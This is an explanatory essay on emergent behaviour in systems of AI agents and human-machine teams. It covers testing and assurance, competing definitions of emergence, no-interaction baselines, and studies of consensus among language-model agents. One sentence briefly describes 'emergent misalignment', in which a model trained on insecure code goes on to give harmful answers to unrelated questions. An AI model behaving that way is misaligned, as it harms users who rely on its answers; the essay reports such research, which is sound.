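# Emergent behaviour in systems of AI agents and human-machine teams: expected or unexpected, desirable or undesirable

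## Systems made of many AI parts and people, and how they are tested

Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of a system's components and is not found in any component on its own. In artificial intelligence, the term applies to systems in which AI agents work with one another or with people and affect what the others do. The effects can be useful or harmful, and designers foresee only some of them. This matters when deciding whether a system is fit for use, because engineers learn much of what they know about a system by testing its parts, and those tests cannot reveal effects that appear only when the parts are combined.

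### Components, agents and teams

A component is any part of a system that somebody can examine separately. In a system that warns a crew of approaching threats, the components include the software module that picks out objects in the sensor data and the crew member who reads the warning.

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over several steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, which interprets and reasons, and the software around it: a memory, tools the model can call on, and a control loop that feeds the result of each step into the next. One example is a protein-design project that the AI company Anthropic described in August 2026. The company set its Claude models to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target,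 as many drugs do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic supplied a long prompt, internet access and a large pool of processors, then left the models to work on their own. Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design and folding programs, and screened the resulting candidates.

A multi-agent system contains two or more AI agents that affect one another's work. Deloitte's *path to agentic transformation*, a 2026 study of American companies, gives an example from a healthcare organisation. A patient asks for an urgent appointment and wants to know the copay, the patient's share of the bill. One agent looks for nearby clinics with free slots while another retrieves the policy and copay details. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks and combines the results, then writes a single reply.

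In a human-machine team, people and AI systems depend on one another to complete a shared task. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a biology laboratory in which agents and human scientists collaborate at every step, and Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* explains how they divided the work. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database in parallel for roughly 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) and narrowed them down to 20 strong candidates. One agent noticed an odd run of repeats in the DNA beside one of the genes. Human scientists set the direction at the start and, working from the agents' findings, did all the laboratory work at the end, which the agents could not do.

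The number of agents in a system is a poor guide to how much emergent behaviour to expect, because the agents may not interact. For example, a thousand agents can each search their own part of a database without ever seeing one another's results.

### Gridlock and the satellite line

Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, explain emergence with two cases that don't involve AI. One is true gridlock, in which city traffic cannot move at all. Each driver does something ordinary, such as following the car ahead into a junction in the expectation that the queue will advance. If the queue stops instead, the car blocks the cross street, and the queue there grows back until it blocks the next junction. Once the blockage extends all the way round a city block, each queue is waiting for the next one to move, so none can. Gridlock arises from the interaction between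 drivers, so studying one driver on an empty road would not reveal it.

The other case is a telephone conversation over a satellite in high orbit. A voice takes about a quarter of a second to reach the other speaker, so a reply takes at least half a second to come back. In ordinary conversation, a silence that long suggests that the other person has nothing to add, so the first speaker starts again just as the reply arrives. Both stop out of politeness, wait, and start again together. Tate and Sparrow attribute this to the combination of normal speech habits and the delay in the link. A technician testing the link alone would find no fault, and the same two people would talk without trouble in one room.

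Tate and Sparrow recall that engineers found it fairly easy to build early autopilots that held a heading and an altitude. It was much harder to work out how pilots and autopilots should share the flying without occasionally crashing an aeroplane. Tate and Sparrow also judge that autonomous systems, alone or with people, are even more prone to unwanted emergent behaviour than purely human systems, but they give no figures.

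### Testing the parts, then the whole

Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about how a system behaves and judging it against stated criteria. Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, which produces data under stated conditions, from evaluation, which applies judgement to the data. Somebody outside the test organisation typically decides whether to put the system into service, and also has to weigh need, cost and schedule.

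Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks a product against its written requirements, from validation, which shows that the product does what its users need under realistic conditions. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as showing that "the product was done right" and validation as showing that "the right product was done". An autopilot that holds its altitude within the specified tolerance passes verification. If crews misread what it is doing and end up in danger, it fails validation. This kind of problem is easy to miss because the written requirements may not mention it.

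Engineers usually build and test a system from its parts upwards. In NASA's sequence, a team makes, buys or reuses subsystems, integrates them, verifies and validates the result, and passes it to the next level of the system, where the steps repeat. This order helps because a fault is easy to find and trace in a single part, but could be almost anywhere in a finished aircraft. Software engineers speak of a test pyramid, with many tests of small parts at the base and few tests of the whole at the top. At each level, testers rely on the results from the level below and test only what the new level adds.

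Engineers who work this way don't assume that testing each part is enough. *System Verification*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, defines the verification of an assembly as a check of every interface and interaction between its elements. This method works very well for bridges because, as Tate and Sparrow point out, an engineer has a very good idea before construction starts of how much load a bridge will carry, so testing only has to confirm that the builders followed the design. Autonomous systems had no such engineering science in 2018. Nobody could calculate from an algorithm, its training data and its decision logic how well the system would perform on a mission, so developers had to experiment. Eight years later, Richard and colleagues still describe the testing of frontier AI models as largely ad hoc.

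### The assurance case

Test results justify confidence in a system only when someone can explain why. Engineers set out this reasoning in an assurance case, which consists of claims about what must hold for the system to be acceptable for its intended use, evidence observed in testing, and an argument for why evidence from the test conditions supports the claims about the system in service. Richard and colleagues warn that if the argument is missing or weak, the claims and test results look like assurance although nobody has examined whether the results support the claims.

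They illustrate the danger with an imaginary planning system for a military headquarters. An orchestrator assigns supply planning, strike options and intelligence collection to three subagents and merges their plans. Each subagent may assume different positions for the forces and a different timetable, so three sound plans can combine into one that nobody can carry out. Testing the subagents separately can't reveal this contradiction, because it arises only when the plans are merged. Evidence that each subagent's plans hold up on their own therefore doesn't support the claim that the merged plan will work, because the argument connecting the two wrongly assumes that workable parts add up to a workable whole. In an ordinary headquarters, staff officers talk to one another while drafting, which serves as a check. That check is lost when the orchestrator takes over the coordination.

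Integration testing exists to catch faults of this kind, but AI agents make it harder. Engineers specify the interface between two conventional pieces of software at design time, and testers can test against that specification. An AI agent instead has to interpret whatever the upstream agent writes during the run, so a subagent in the assembled system works on inputs that no tester ever gave it. An agent that retains context between sessions also changes with use. After a week in service, it is no longer quite the agent that the testers examined, even though nobody has changed its code. Errors can also spread between agents, and an error may seem more credible each time an agent passes it on.

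Testing the complete system is only a partial answer, because the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of agents and the results vary from one run to the next. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the variation between runs, so a tester could not have distinguished those effects from chance.

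Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, most of them from American, British and NATO sources, and reasoned about which of the underlying assumptions AI agents weaken. They ran no experiments. Their work gives good reason to think that test results for individual parts can fail to apply to the whole system, but it does not show how often this happens. Testing the parts still has some value. For example, a subagent that cannot plan supplies on its own is unlikely to be able to do so as part of a larger system.

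### The 2020 report and the years since

Daniel Porter, Michael McAnally, Chad Bieber and Heather Wojton classified emergent behaviour as expected or unexpected and as desirable or undesirable, a scheme they credit to 2013 work by Ferreira and colleagues. Their report, *Trustworthy Autonomy: A Roadmap to Assurance, Part I: System Effectiveness*, appeared in May 2020. They wrote it for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit body that advises the US government on security and science policy. Tate and Sparrow were also on the institute's staff. The report's readers were the people who test and evaluate systems for the US Department of Defense.

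Those readers had broad policy recommendations and the improvised solutions of individual programmes, with little in between. Even finding the AI systems was difficult. When the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI, none replied, although the centre's own count ran to several hundred. Porter and colleagues list six challenges for testers, the fifth of which is emergence. Testers should confirm that the emergent behaviour designers expect and want actually works, and reduce the probability of unexpected, undesirable emergent behaviour.

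They were concerned because people's role was changing. Military systems have often worked together poorly, and their operators have compensated. As operators move from running a system to only monitoring it, or leave it altogether, inflexible programs interact without anyone between them who can adapt.

Porter and colleagues also used the word "team" strictly. They imagine an AI aircraft flying as wingman to a human pilot. It holds formation, engages the targets the pilot picks and warns of threats, but takes no account of the wider mission. In their view this aircraft is a tool, and for testing purposes its formation flying differs little from that of a glider on a tether. Testers can check each of its tasks separately. A true teammate would share the pilot's higher-level goal, affect the situation the pilot faces, and adjust its decisions to the pilot's own. Testers would then have to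 examine how well it chooses among all the mission's tasks, given what its teammates are doing. In 2020 they thought most available systems were better described as tools.

They also guessed that the problems of testing for emergence were probably more than five years away, and urged an early start because solutions would take a long time. Companies have since begun to run AI agents in teams. Deloitte surveyed 501 American business leaders between April and June 2026, and 15% reported scaled, orchestrated use of multi-agent systems. Every organisation in the sample was at least piloting agents, so the share among all companies is presumably lower. A quarter of respondents expected agents to coordinate across business functions within two years, and 58% within four.

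The department that Porter and colleagues wrote for, now called the Department of War, has moved in the same direction. On 25 June 2026, according to the news outlet MeriTalk, it unveiled Agent Network, a project to supply military commanders with AI agents under human supervision. The announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes an interoperable network of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It promised rigorous testing throughout development and fielding but did not describe the methods.

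## What counts as emergent

Porter and colleagues define emergence as an effect of interaction that no part has on its own. They define it explicitly because there are several competing formal definitions and many people use the word with no definition in mind. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) makes much the same complaint and adds that the term has become a buzzword.

The definition is broad. Logic gates connected in feedback loops can hold a value, which a single gate can't do, so *Engineering Emergence*, by Stepney, Polack and Turner, includes computer memory among its examples of emergence. By the same reasoning, nearly every working machine is emergent in some respect, so testers learn very little from being told only that a system shows emergence. Porter and colleagues add that testers should assess the extent of emergent behaviour's impact, rather than just whether it is present.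 Two cars briefly delaying each other at a junction and gridlock across a whole city both count as emergent, but the gridlock has a far greater impact.

Two other common uses of the word in AI describe how a single model changes with size or training, not interaction between components. "Emergent abilities" are skills that small language models lack and larger ones have. Some may be artefacts of how researchers score the models, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right to earn a mark, and its errors on different digits are independent. If its accuracy per digit rises from 80% to 95%, its share of correct answers rises from about 11% to 60%, although the underlying skill has improved only moderately. In "emergent misalignment", a model trained on one kind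 of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

### Strong and weak emergence

A property of a whole is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts and how they interact. In the version Bedau examines in *Weak Emergence* (1997), the property also affects the parts through a causal power that does not come from them. Bedau accepts that this is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic". Scientists also showed little sign of needing the idea. Its recent defenders all cited the same papers, by Polanyi on embryonic cells and Sperry on consciousness, most of which were about 25 years old.

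Test and evaluation does not need the concept of strong emergence. Somebody who knew every driver's position and habits could predict gridlock by following the cars one step at a time. Bedau based a weaker notion of emergence on this kind of derivation. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules repeatedly and seeing what happens.

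The Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, is the standard example. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. A square block of four living cells never changes, which is clear without running the game because each living cell has three living neighbours and no dead cell beside the block has more than two. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, grows irregularly and sends out small travelling patterns called gliders. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and what it leaves behind fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau classes the fact that its growth stops as weakly emergent because the only known way to discover it is to run the game.

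Bedau insists that emergence depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, not on whether anybody has found one. If none exists, even an immensely fast calculator would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that this definition captures only a limit on what people can know. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that a system with no computational shortcut may still be predictable and not emergent.

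The definition is also hard for engineers to apply, because certifying an effect as weakly emergent would require proving that no shortcut exists. Even for the R pentomino, Bedau says only that nobody knows of one. The definition also leaves out any effect that a short calculation can predict, however much damage the effect does. Testers mainly need to know what difference the interaction makes, but the definition sorts effects by how hard they are to derive.

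### The surprise test

Researchers in artificial life build simulated creatures and watch what they do. By the late 1990s, some of them were calling almost any startling result emergent. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test for granting the label, inspired by Turing's test for machine intelligence. It has three conditions:

- **Design:** the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language.
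- **Observation:** an observer who fully understands the design describes the behaviour of the running system in a different language.
- **Surprise:** the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

The behaviour of Langton's ant counts as emergent. The ant walks on a grid of black and white cells. It paints a black cell white and turns left, and it paints a white cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, it builds a "highway", a repeating band of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. The rules cover only single cells and single turns, and even an observer who knows them well doesn't expect the highway.

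Simulated flocking is harder to classify. In Reynolds's 1987 model, each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, steers towards their average heading and moves towards their average position. The flock parts smoothly around an obstacle and closes up again behind it. Ronald and colleagues consider this a clear case of emergence in 1987. They suggest that the same behaviour may no longer count, because widespread use in computer graphics has made it familiar.

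Stepney and colleagues object that a scientific property cannot depend on an observer's ignorance. If surprise were necessary, a glider in the Game of Life would be emergent only the first time somebody saw one, and only if nobody had described it to them beforehand. They propose novelty instead, so that a system is emergent when describing the whole requires concepts that are absent from the description of the parts. "Glider" is such a concept, because the rules of the Game of Life refer only to cells.

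Ronald and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They note that people are easily surprised, so the observer should ask how much effort it takes to connect the rules with the behaviour. This makes the test more consistent, but its result still depends on the observer. Vega and Nowzari (2025) accept this in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* and argue that emergence is ultimately subjective, shaped less by the system than by the observer's perception and tacit knowledge.

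They may well be right about how people use the word. But gridlock delays an ambulance just as much when the city's traffic engineers have seen it many times before. It seems better to record surprise separately, as a fact about what particular people had predicted. The designer and the tester can then disagree about whether an effect was expected and still agree that it was emergent.

### Subtracting the parts from the whole

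Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, offer a method that does not need a surprised observer, or even any advance idea of what the emergent behaviour will look like. Building on earlier work by Kubik, they list the states that the interacting system reaches. They then list the states that anyone could obtain by combining the parts' separate behaviours, and subtract the second list from the first:

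emergent states = states of the interacting whole − combined states of the separate parts

They demonstrate it with ten simulated birds, five ducks and five geese, on an eight-by-eight grid. Ducks fly up to two cells per step and geese up to three, and all follow rules much like Reynolds's. A state records where each bird is and how it is moving.

The first list comes from simulating the birds together. The number of possible states is finite, so one eventually recurs, and the simulation stops there. In the run that Szabo and Teo illustrate, step 12 repeated the state from step 4, so the list contains the twelve states from steps 0 to 11.

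For the second list, each bird flies alone. With no neighbours to react to, it keeps its velocity and passes through a fixed series of cells. Szabo and Teo then superimpose these solo flights, combining every state of each bird with every state of all the others. They repeat this for every order of the birds, because two solo flights may use the same cell and only the bird on top will appear there.

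The subtraction removes the starting state, which is on both lists, and leaves eleven emergent states. Someone who knows the system still has to interpret them. Szabo and Teo defined a flock as at least five birds of one type flying together, each with an immediate neighbour of its own type. Ten of the eleven states met that criterion.

The second list makes the method very expensive, as their results for different numbers of birds show:

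| Birds | States when flying together | Combined solo states | Emergent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 767 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 70,118 | 12 |
| 8 | 13 | 509,103 | 9 |
| 10 | 26 | 13,314,066 | 23 |

Most of the combined states could never occur. For example, one might pair a duck's position at step 2 with a goose's position at step 9. In the worst case, a mobile bird could be in any cell, so *n* birds on a grid of *c* cells have *c*ⁿ combinations of positions, ignoring velocities. For ten birds on 64 cells, that is about a billion billion. The actual calculation for ten birds took about an hour. Nobody could list the combined states for a team of AI agents that write to one another in ordinary language.

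Szabo and Teo therefore devised a shortcut that avoids the second list. For each state, they calculate how much it differs from the birds' starting state, remove the part that solo flight would explain, and express the rest on a scale from 0 to 1. Any state that scores above a chosen threshold counts as emergent. With a threshold of 0.1, the program processed 1,024 birds on a grid of 128 by 128 cells in about nine hours.

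It labelled 4,060 of the 4,072 states emergent, which does not narrow the search much. The result also depends on the threshold and on which attributes the analyst chooses to measure. The shortcut also misses indirect interactions, which matter a good deal for software agents. For example, one agent may alter a shared file and another may act on it hours later, without any message passing between them.

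Still, measuring emergence on a scale has advantages over labelling behaviour as emergent or not. Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in an earlier comparison of such measures in *Understanding Complex Systems*, point out that an analyst can start with the states that show the strongest interaction, where emergent properties are most likely to appear. This fits Porter and colleagues' view that emergence comes in degrees. But strong interaction doesn't always have a large impact, since two agents can exchange thousands of messages without changing anything their user cares about.

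### The no-interaction baseline

The second list is a kind of no-interaction baseline, meaning what the same components achieve when they cannot affect one another. A baseline can also be a single number, which is much easier to obtain.

Suppose two drones are searching for a missing walker, and each has enough battery to cover 30% of the area. If each drone picks its 30% at random, it misses any given spot with probability 0.7. Both miss the spot with probability 0.7², or 0.49, so together they cover 51% of the area on average. They waste the rest of their effort searching the same ground twice. If they instead divide the area by radioing each other which squares they have taken, they search nothing twice and cover 60%, an emergent gain of 9 percentage points.

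That total is exactly the sum of the parts, 30% plus 30%. If emergence means a whole that is "more than the sum of its parts", nothing emergent has happened, even though the radio link has improved the search. The phrase is a modern version of a remark by Aristotle, but in the passage Stepney and colleagues quote, he said only that the whole is something "beside the parts".

Two search drones that each cover 30% of an area cannot cover more than 60% together, however well they cooperate. A test that required them to exceed the sum of their individual coverage would therefore never detect their cooperation. Cooperation adds more coverage with three drones than with two. Three that ignore one another cover 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, while three that divide the area cover 90%, a gain of 24.3 points.

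The baseline can also show when interaction makes the result worse. If both drones react to the same bright patch and search the same ground, they cover 30%, which is 21 points less than if they had searched independently. Both 51% and 30% fall short of the sum, but interaction causes the shortfall only in the second case. For these reasons, "more than the sum of its parts" is a poor test of emergence, and the no-interaction baseline is a better one.

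The subtraction of states also misses something in the drone example. Two drones that choose at random will sometimes pick separate ground, so the list of combined separate behaviours already includes every division of the area that the cooperating drones could reach, and the subtraction leaves nothing. Interaction has made an already possible good outcome reliable, which only a comparison of averages can detect.

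Because the baseline is an average, a single flight is weak evidence. Two drones that don't interact may cover anything from 30% to 60%, depending on luck. A fair comparison also keeps the drones and their batteries the same and removes only the interaction.

There has to be some interaction to remove, but according to *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), many claims about "multi-agent" behaviour come from studies without any. In research on herd effects, for instance, experimenters have put a line such as "10 others chose A" into the prompt of a single model. Such an experiment can show how a model responds to being told about a crowd, but not how a crowd of models behaves.

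*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes measuring "collaboration gain", the performance of a multi-agent system divided by the best performance of a single agent with the same total budget. The paper counts a design factor as a real cause of collaboration only if this ratio exceeds 1. A single drone with twice the battery would cover 60% of the area, since it can avoid ground it has already searched. The ratio for the pair that divides the area is therefore 60/60, or 1, so by this measure collaboration has gained nothing. The two measures are compatible because the ratio helps a buyer choose between one large drone and two small ones, while the 9-point difference helps someone who already owns two decide whether to link them.

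Riedl and Rosas would define emergence through information instead. They divide the information that components provide about an outcome into information that one component alone provides, information that several provide redundantly, and "synergistic" information, which is available only from the components taken together. (This is different from synergy in a human-machine team.) For example, suppose a stairwell light is on when its two switches are in different positions and off when they match, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. You can work out whether the light is on from the positions of both switches, but knowing only one position doesn't help you predict it. Under their proposal, behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task.

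Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried this on groups of ten AI agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group's numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Groups with no special instructions showed synergistic information but little coordination. When Riedl gave the agents personas and told them to think about what the others might do, their contributions complemented one another. Synergistic and redundant information predicted success only in combination.

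The method can therefore detect structure in a group that a score would miss. It doesn't show whether the structure helps, so a tester would also need the baseline. The full calculation becomes intractable with six or more components, so researchers have to use pairs, small subsets or summary measures.

### Hard cases

Porter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that cannot distinguish roads from other surfaces and takes a "shortcut" through a cornfield. They deny that this is emergence, because the behaviour was fully predictable from the car's own elements and the designers or testers had failed to consider some of the places where the car might drive. The baseline supports them, since the car would still drive into the cornfield if there were no other traffic.

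The gap in the car's design is in a single component, the perception module, which accepts a field as a road. One could object that the car has parts of its own, and that the shortcut also requires a route planner that prefers short paths. But a tester could find the error with the planner switched off, by showing the perception module a picture of a cornfield.

In other machines, the modules produce a behaviour together. Steels described a robot with two simple behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls. Together they make it travel along a wall, keeping its distance, although neither senses or uses that distance. Steels considered the wall-following emergent. Ronald and colleagues disagreed, because an observer who knows the two behaviours can easily deduce the result. If emergence means an effect of interaction, Steels was right, since neither behaviour would keep the robot beside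 the wall without the other. On that definition, the wall-following is emergent but expected, because it is easy to deduce.

Whether wall-following is emergent also depends on what one treats as a component, so anyone claiming emergence needs to specify the components. The manager of a warehouse with fifty such robots may treat each robot as a component, in which case wall-following is just something each one does. To the engineer who maintains the software, the components are modules, and wall-following is produced by two of them together, so a change to either could destroy it. Porter and colleagues predict that many autonomous systems will depend on internal interactions of this kind, and warn that a new module connected to only one other may still affect everything downstream. Similarly, if a human planner assigns each drone its own area before take-off, the drones need not interact,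 and the 9 points are emergent only if the planner counts as part of the system.

A fault that spreads from one component to others is harder to classify. Suppose an altitude sensor reads 100 metres too high, and the cockpit display, the autopilot and the flight log all use its reading. All three are now wrong because they are connected to the sensor. This doesn't seem to be emergent, though the definition taken literally might cover it. The error was already in the sensor, where a technician could have found it by testing the sensor alone, and the connections only passed it on.

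An error counts as emergent if the components add to it by interacting. If two modules keep adjusting to each other's output until a 100-metre error reaches 500 metres, the interaction produced the extra 400 metres. Similarly, when one agent's mistake gains credibility as other AI agents pass it on, the group produces the unwarranted confidence.

In another case from Porter and colleagues, there may be no faulty part. In pursuing its goals, one autonomous system creates situations that a second system never encountered in training. The second system behaves oddly, and others that rely on it may then go wrong too. As in the cornfield case, a system meets conditions that its developers overlooked, but here those conditions exist only because the first system is operating nearby. If testers ran each system alone, in the conditions it would meet alone, they might find nothing wrong with either.

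## Expected and unexpected emergent behaviour

An emergent effect is expected if the designers or testers stated it in advance, as a prediction or within a declared range. A claim that an effect was unexpected must specify who did not expect it, when, and what information they had. For example, gridlock on the evening before a holiday may surprise a visitor but not traffic engineers who have studied the city for years.

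Much emergent behaviour can be predicted. Porter and colleagues warn against using "emergent" as a synonym for "unexpected", but some researchers build unpredictability into the definition. On that view, as Vega and Nowzari describe it, predicting emergence is a contradiction, because the only way to learn what will happen is to "press play and find out".

### Four kinds of history

Designers sometimes predict an emergent effect because they built the system to produce it. Vega and Nowzari describe robots designed to form a rotating ring around a target. Each robot's controller pushes it round the target and corrects its spacing from its neighbours. The ring is emergent because a lone robot could circle the target but could not be evenly spaced.

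Other effects are easy to calculate, but nobody does the calculation. The Register (2011) reported on two online booksellers whose programs each set the price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, based on the other's price. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival then set its own at 1.270589 times that new price. Each round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so it doubled roughly every three days. The price reached $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The spiral came from the interaction, since either program would have changed its price only once against a competitor with a fixed price. Anybody who knew both rules could have found the problem with one multiplication, but each seller presumably knew only their own.

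Sometimes people can discover an effect only by running the system or simulating it. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) paired AI agents at random and had each choose one of two words. Both agents gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, but the prompt did not mention a wider group. Most groups nevertheless settled on one word. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The researchers have a theory for very large groups, but they found the threshold of six by simulation. They had recorded how likely the model was to choose each word in each of the 1,365 possible states of an agent's memory, but they still needed the simulation to find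 out what six agents would do together.

The reversal also contradicted the prediction of the minimal naming game, an established model of how groups settle on a word, which Flint and colleagues used as a benchmark. In this model, each agent has a fixed leaning and the group tends to adopt the word its members favour. Groups running Microsoft's Phi-4 came closest to the benchmark, but even they departed from it strongly for five of the eleven word pairs. The failed prediction points to a wrong assumption in the naming game, which treats an agent's leaning as fixed when a language model's leaning changes with what is in its memory.

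### Whose expectation

The same reversal can therefore be classified in two ways. It contradicted the expectations of anyone who relied on the naming game, while someone with no theory just learned about it from the simulation. Vega and Nowzari argue more generally that such classifications depend on the observer.

They imagine a passer-by who sees six objects moving in unison round a circle. The objects may be parts of one rotating body, like the ducks on a merry-go-round, or their surroundings may be carrying them along. They may be robots that each turn one way when a simple sensor detects another robot ahead and the other way when it does not. Or an engineer may have designed their controllers to make them form a circle. The objects follow the same paths in every case, so the passer-by cannot tell which explanation is right by watching them.

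Now suppose the robots' programmer is standing beside the passer-by. Both see the same circle, but only the passer-by is surprised. Whether behaviour is "unexpected" therefore depends on what the observer knew beforehand.

An engineer could object that this makes the category useless. Testers can't classify an effect as expected or unexpected if the answer differs between readers and changes as people learn. Hindsight adds to the problem, because after an accident some people will say they saw it coming. A contractor whose system has done something odd also has a motive to say it was intentional.

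Vega and Nowzari accept that a classification should not drift in this way, so they define it relative to a particular body of knowledge. Testers can apply this definition by writing down their predictions before a test, along with who made them, what information they used, which version of the system they had in mind and what range of results they would accept. Anyone can then check the dated record to see whether an effect was expected.

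### Writing the prediction down

The two search drones that divide an area by radio should cover 60% of it. Before the trials, the testers might write that average coverage over 20 flights will be between 57% and 60%. If the drones average 58%, the result is expected. If they average 52%, the result contradicts the prediction, and the testers should suspect the radio link, because drones that ignore each other average 51%. If the drones average 59% but repeatedly come close to colliding on the way home, the near misses are unexpected but don't contradict the prediction, because the testers predicted nothing about the return flight.

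*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes a real record of this kind. On 23 August 2026, before an experiment on networks of language models, the researchers saved a file containing their prediction of a transition point of 0.435 ± 0.03 and their criteria for judging the result. They also stored a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which would no longer match if anybody edited it. They kept these records themselves rather than with an independent registry, so outsiders still have to trust them to some extent. The paper says that some later predictions used only data from single agents but were calculated after the group experiments, so those effects could have been predicted in advance but were not.

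Recording predictions in advance is most useful when they fail. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) asked a language model to make decisions for households in a simulated economy and fitted simple formulas to its answers, aiming to replace a large population with one average household. Itkin registered five predictions about when this would work if households saw slightly wrong versions of an economic signal. All five held for spending decisions, but two failed for decisions about whether to work. One failed prediction was that independent errors in what households saw would cancel out as the population grew. Instead, an error of 0.018 remained in populations of 100 to 3,200 households.

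Itkin worked out the reason afterwards. The households' willingness to work levels off, so misreading the signal in one direction changes their decisions more than misreading it in the other. These households did not affect one another, so the leftover error was not emergent. But the record served the same purpose as it would in a test of emergent behaviour, because without it readers could have mistaken the later explanation for a prediction.

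A predicted range has to be narrow enough that a result could fall outside it. A forecast that drones will cover between 0% and 100% of an area is useless because it rules nothing out. But even a fairly wide range can reveal an effect that nobody has imagined. Suppose one of the booksellers had started at $100 and predicted that the price would stay below $500. The spiral would have broken that limit in about a week, so the seller could have detected it without knowing that the other program existed. However, the method covers only quantities that somebody has thought to measure.

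### Consensus among a thousand agents

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia; preprint 2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026) shows how researchers can make an emergent effect predictable. It examines whether AI agents reach a consensus when nobody tells them to and they have no reason to prefer either option.

The researchers used ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and every agent in a group ran on the same model. The two opinions were labelled k and z, and half the agents started with each. Because models favour some labels over others, such as "yes" over "no", the researchers swapped the two letters at random during the run.

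At each step, the simulation picked one agent at random, showed it the current opinions of all the others under random names, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt called the others "friends" but did not ask for agreement or offer a reward. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and was not shown its own opinion.

The researchers ran groups of 50 agents for ten rounds of 50 steps each. In all 20 runs, groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous. Groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did, and Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement but did not reach it in time. The no-interaction baseline shows that the consensus was emergent. If 50 agents chose letters at random without seeing one another's choices, the chance of unanimity would be about one in 560 trillion.

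To explain these results, the researchers measured how an agent's choice depends on the current majority. They describe the state of the group by a number *m*, the difference between the two camps divided by the size of the group. If 30 agents support k and 20 support z, *m* is 10/50, or 0.2. The probability that the next agent chooses k is approximately

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so the probability rises from 0 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. If β is 0, the agent ignores the others and picks at random. In the example, β = 1 gives a 60% chance of choosing k, and β = 3 gives 77%. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose agents tended to go against small majorities.

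A majority force of 1 is a threshold. In the example, k has 60% of the group, and with β = 1 the next agent also chooses k about 60% of the time, so the majority stays roughly the same size. With a higher β, agents choose k more often than its current share, and the majority tends to grow. With a lower β, the majority shrinks towards an even split.

Physicists already knew this formula from the Curie–Weiss model, perhaps the simplest model of a ferromagnet such as iron. Each atom has a spin that points up or down and tends to align with the average of all the others, but heat disturbs this alignment. The majority force β corresponds to the inverse of the temperature, so a high β corresponds to cold iron. As the iron cools below a critical temperature, β rises above 1 and most of the spins line up, although nothing outside the iron determines which way they point.

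The group settles near a value *m** that satisfies *m** = tanh(β*m**). When β is below 1, the only solution is 0, an even split. When β is 1.5, the solution is about 0.86 in either direction, so 93% of the agents agree and 7% do not.

Unanimity requires a stronger force, and the force required increases with group size. With β = 2, an agent that sees a unanimous group still dissents about 1.8% of the time. A group of 50 would average about 0.9 dissenters per round and so would often be unanimous, but a group of 1,000 would average 18. De Marzo and colleagues put the threshold for β at about half the natural logarithm of the group's size. The time to reach unanimity grows slowly with group size above this threshold but exponentially below it, so in practice a group below the threshold never becomes unanimous.

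For most models, the majority force itself also weakens as groups grow. The largest group that can readily become unanimous is the one where the falling force meets the rising requirement:

| Model | Estimated size limit | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 agents | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 agents | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 agents | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 agents | limit not reached |

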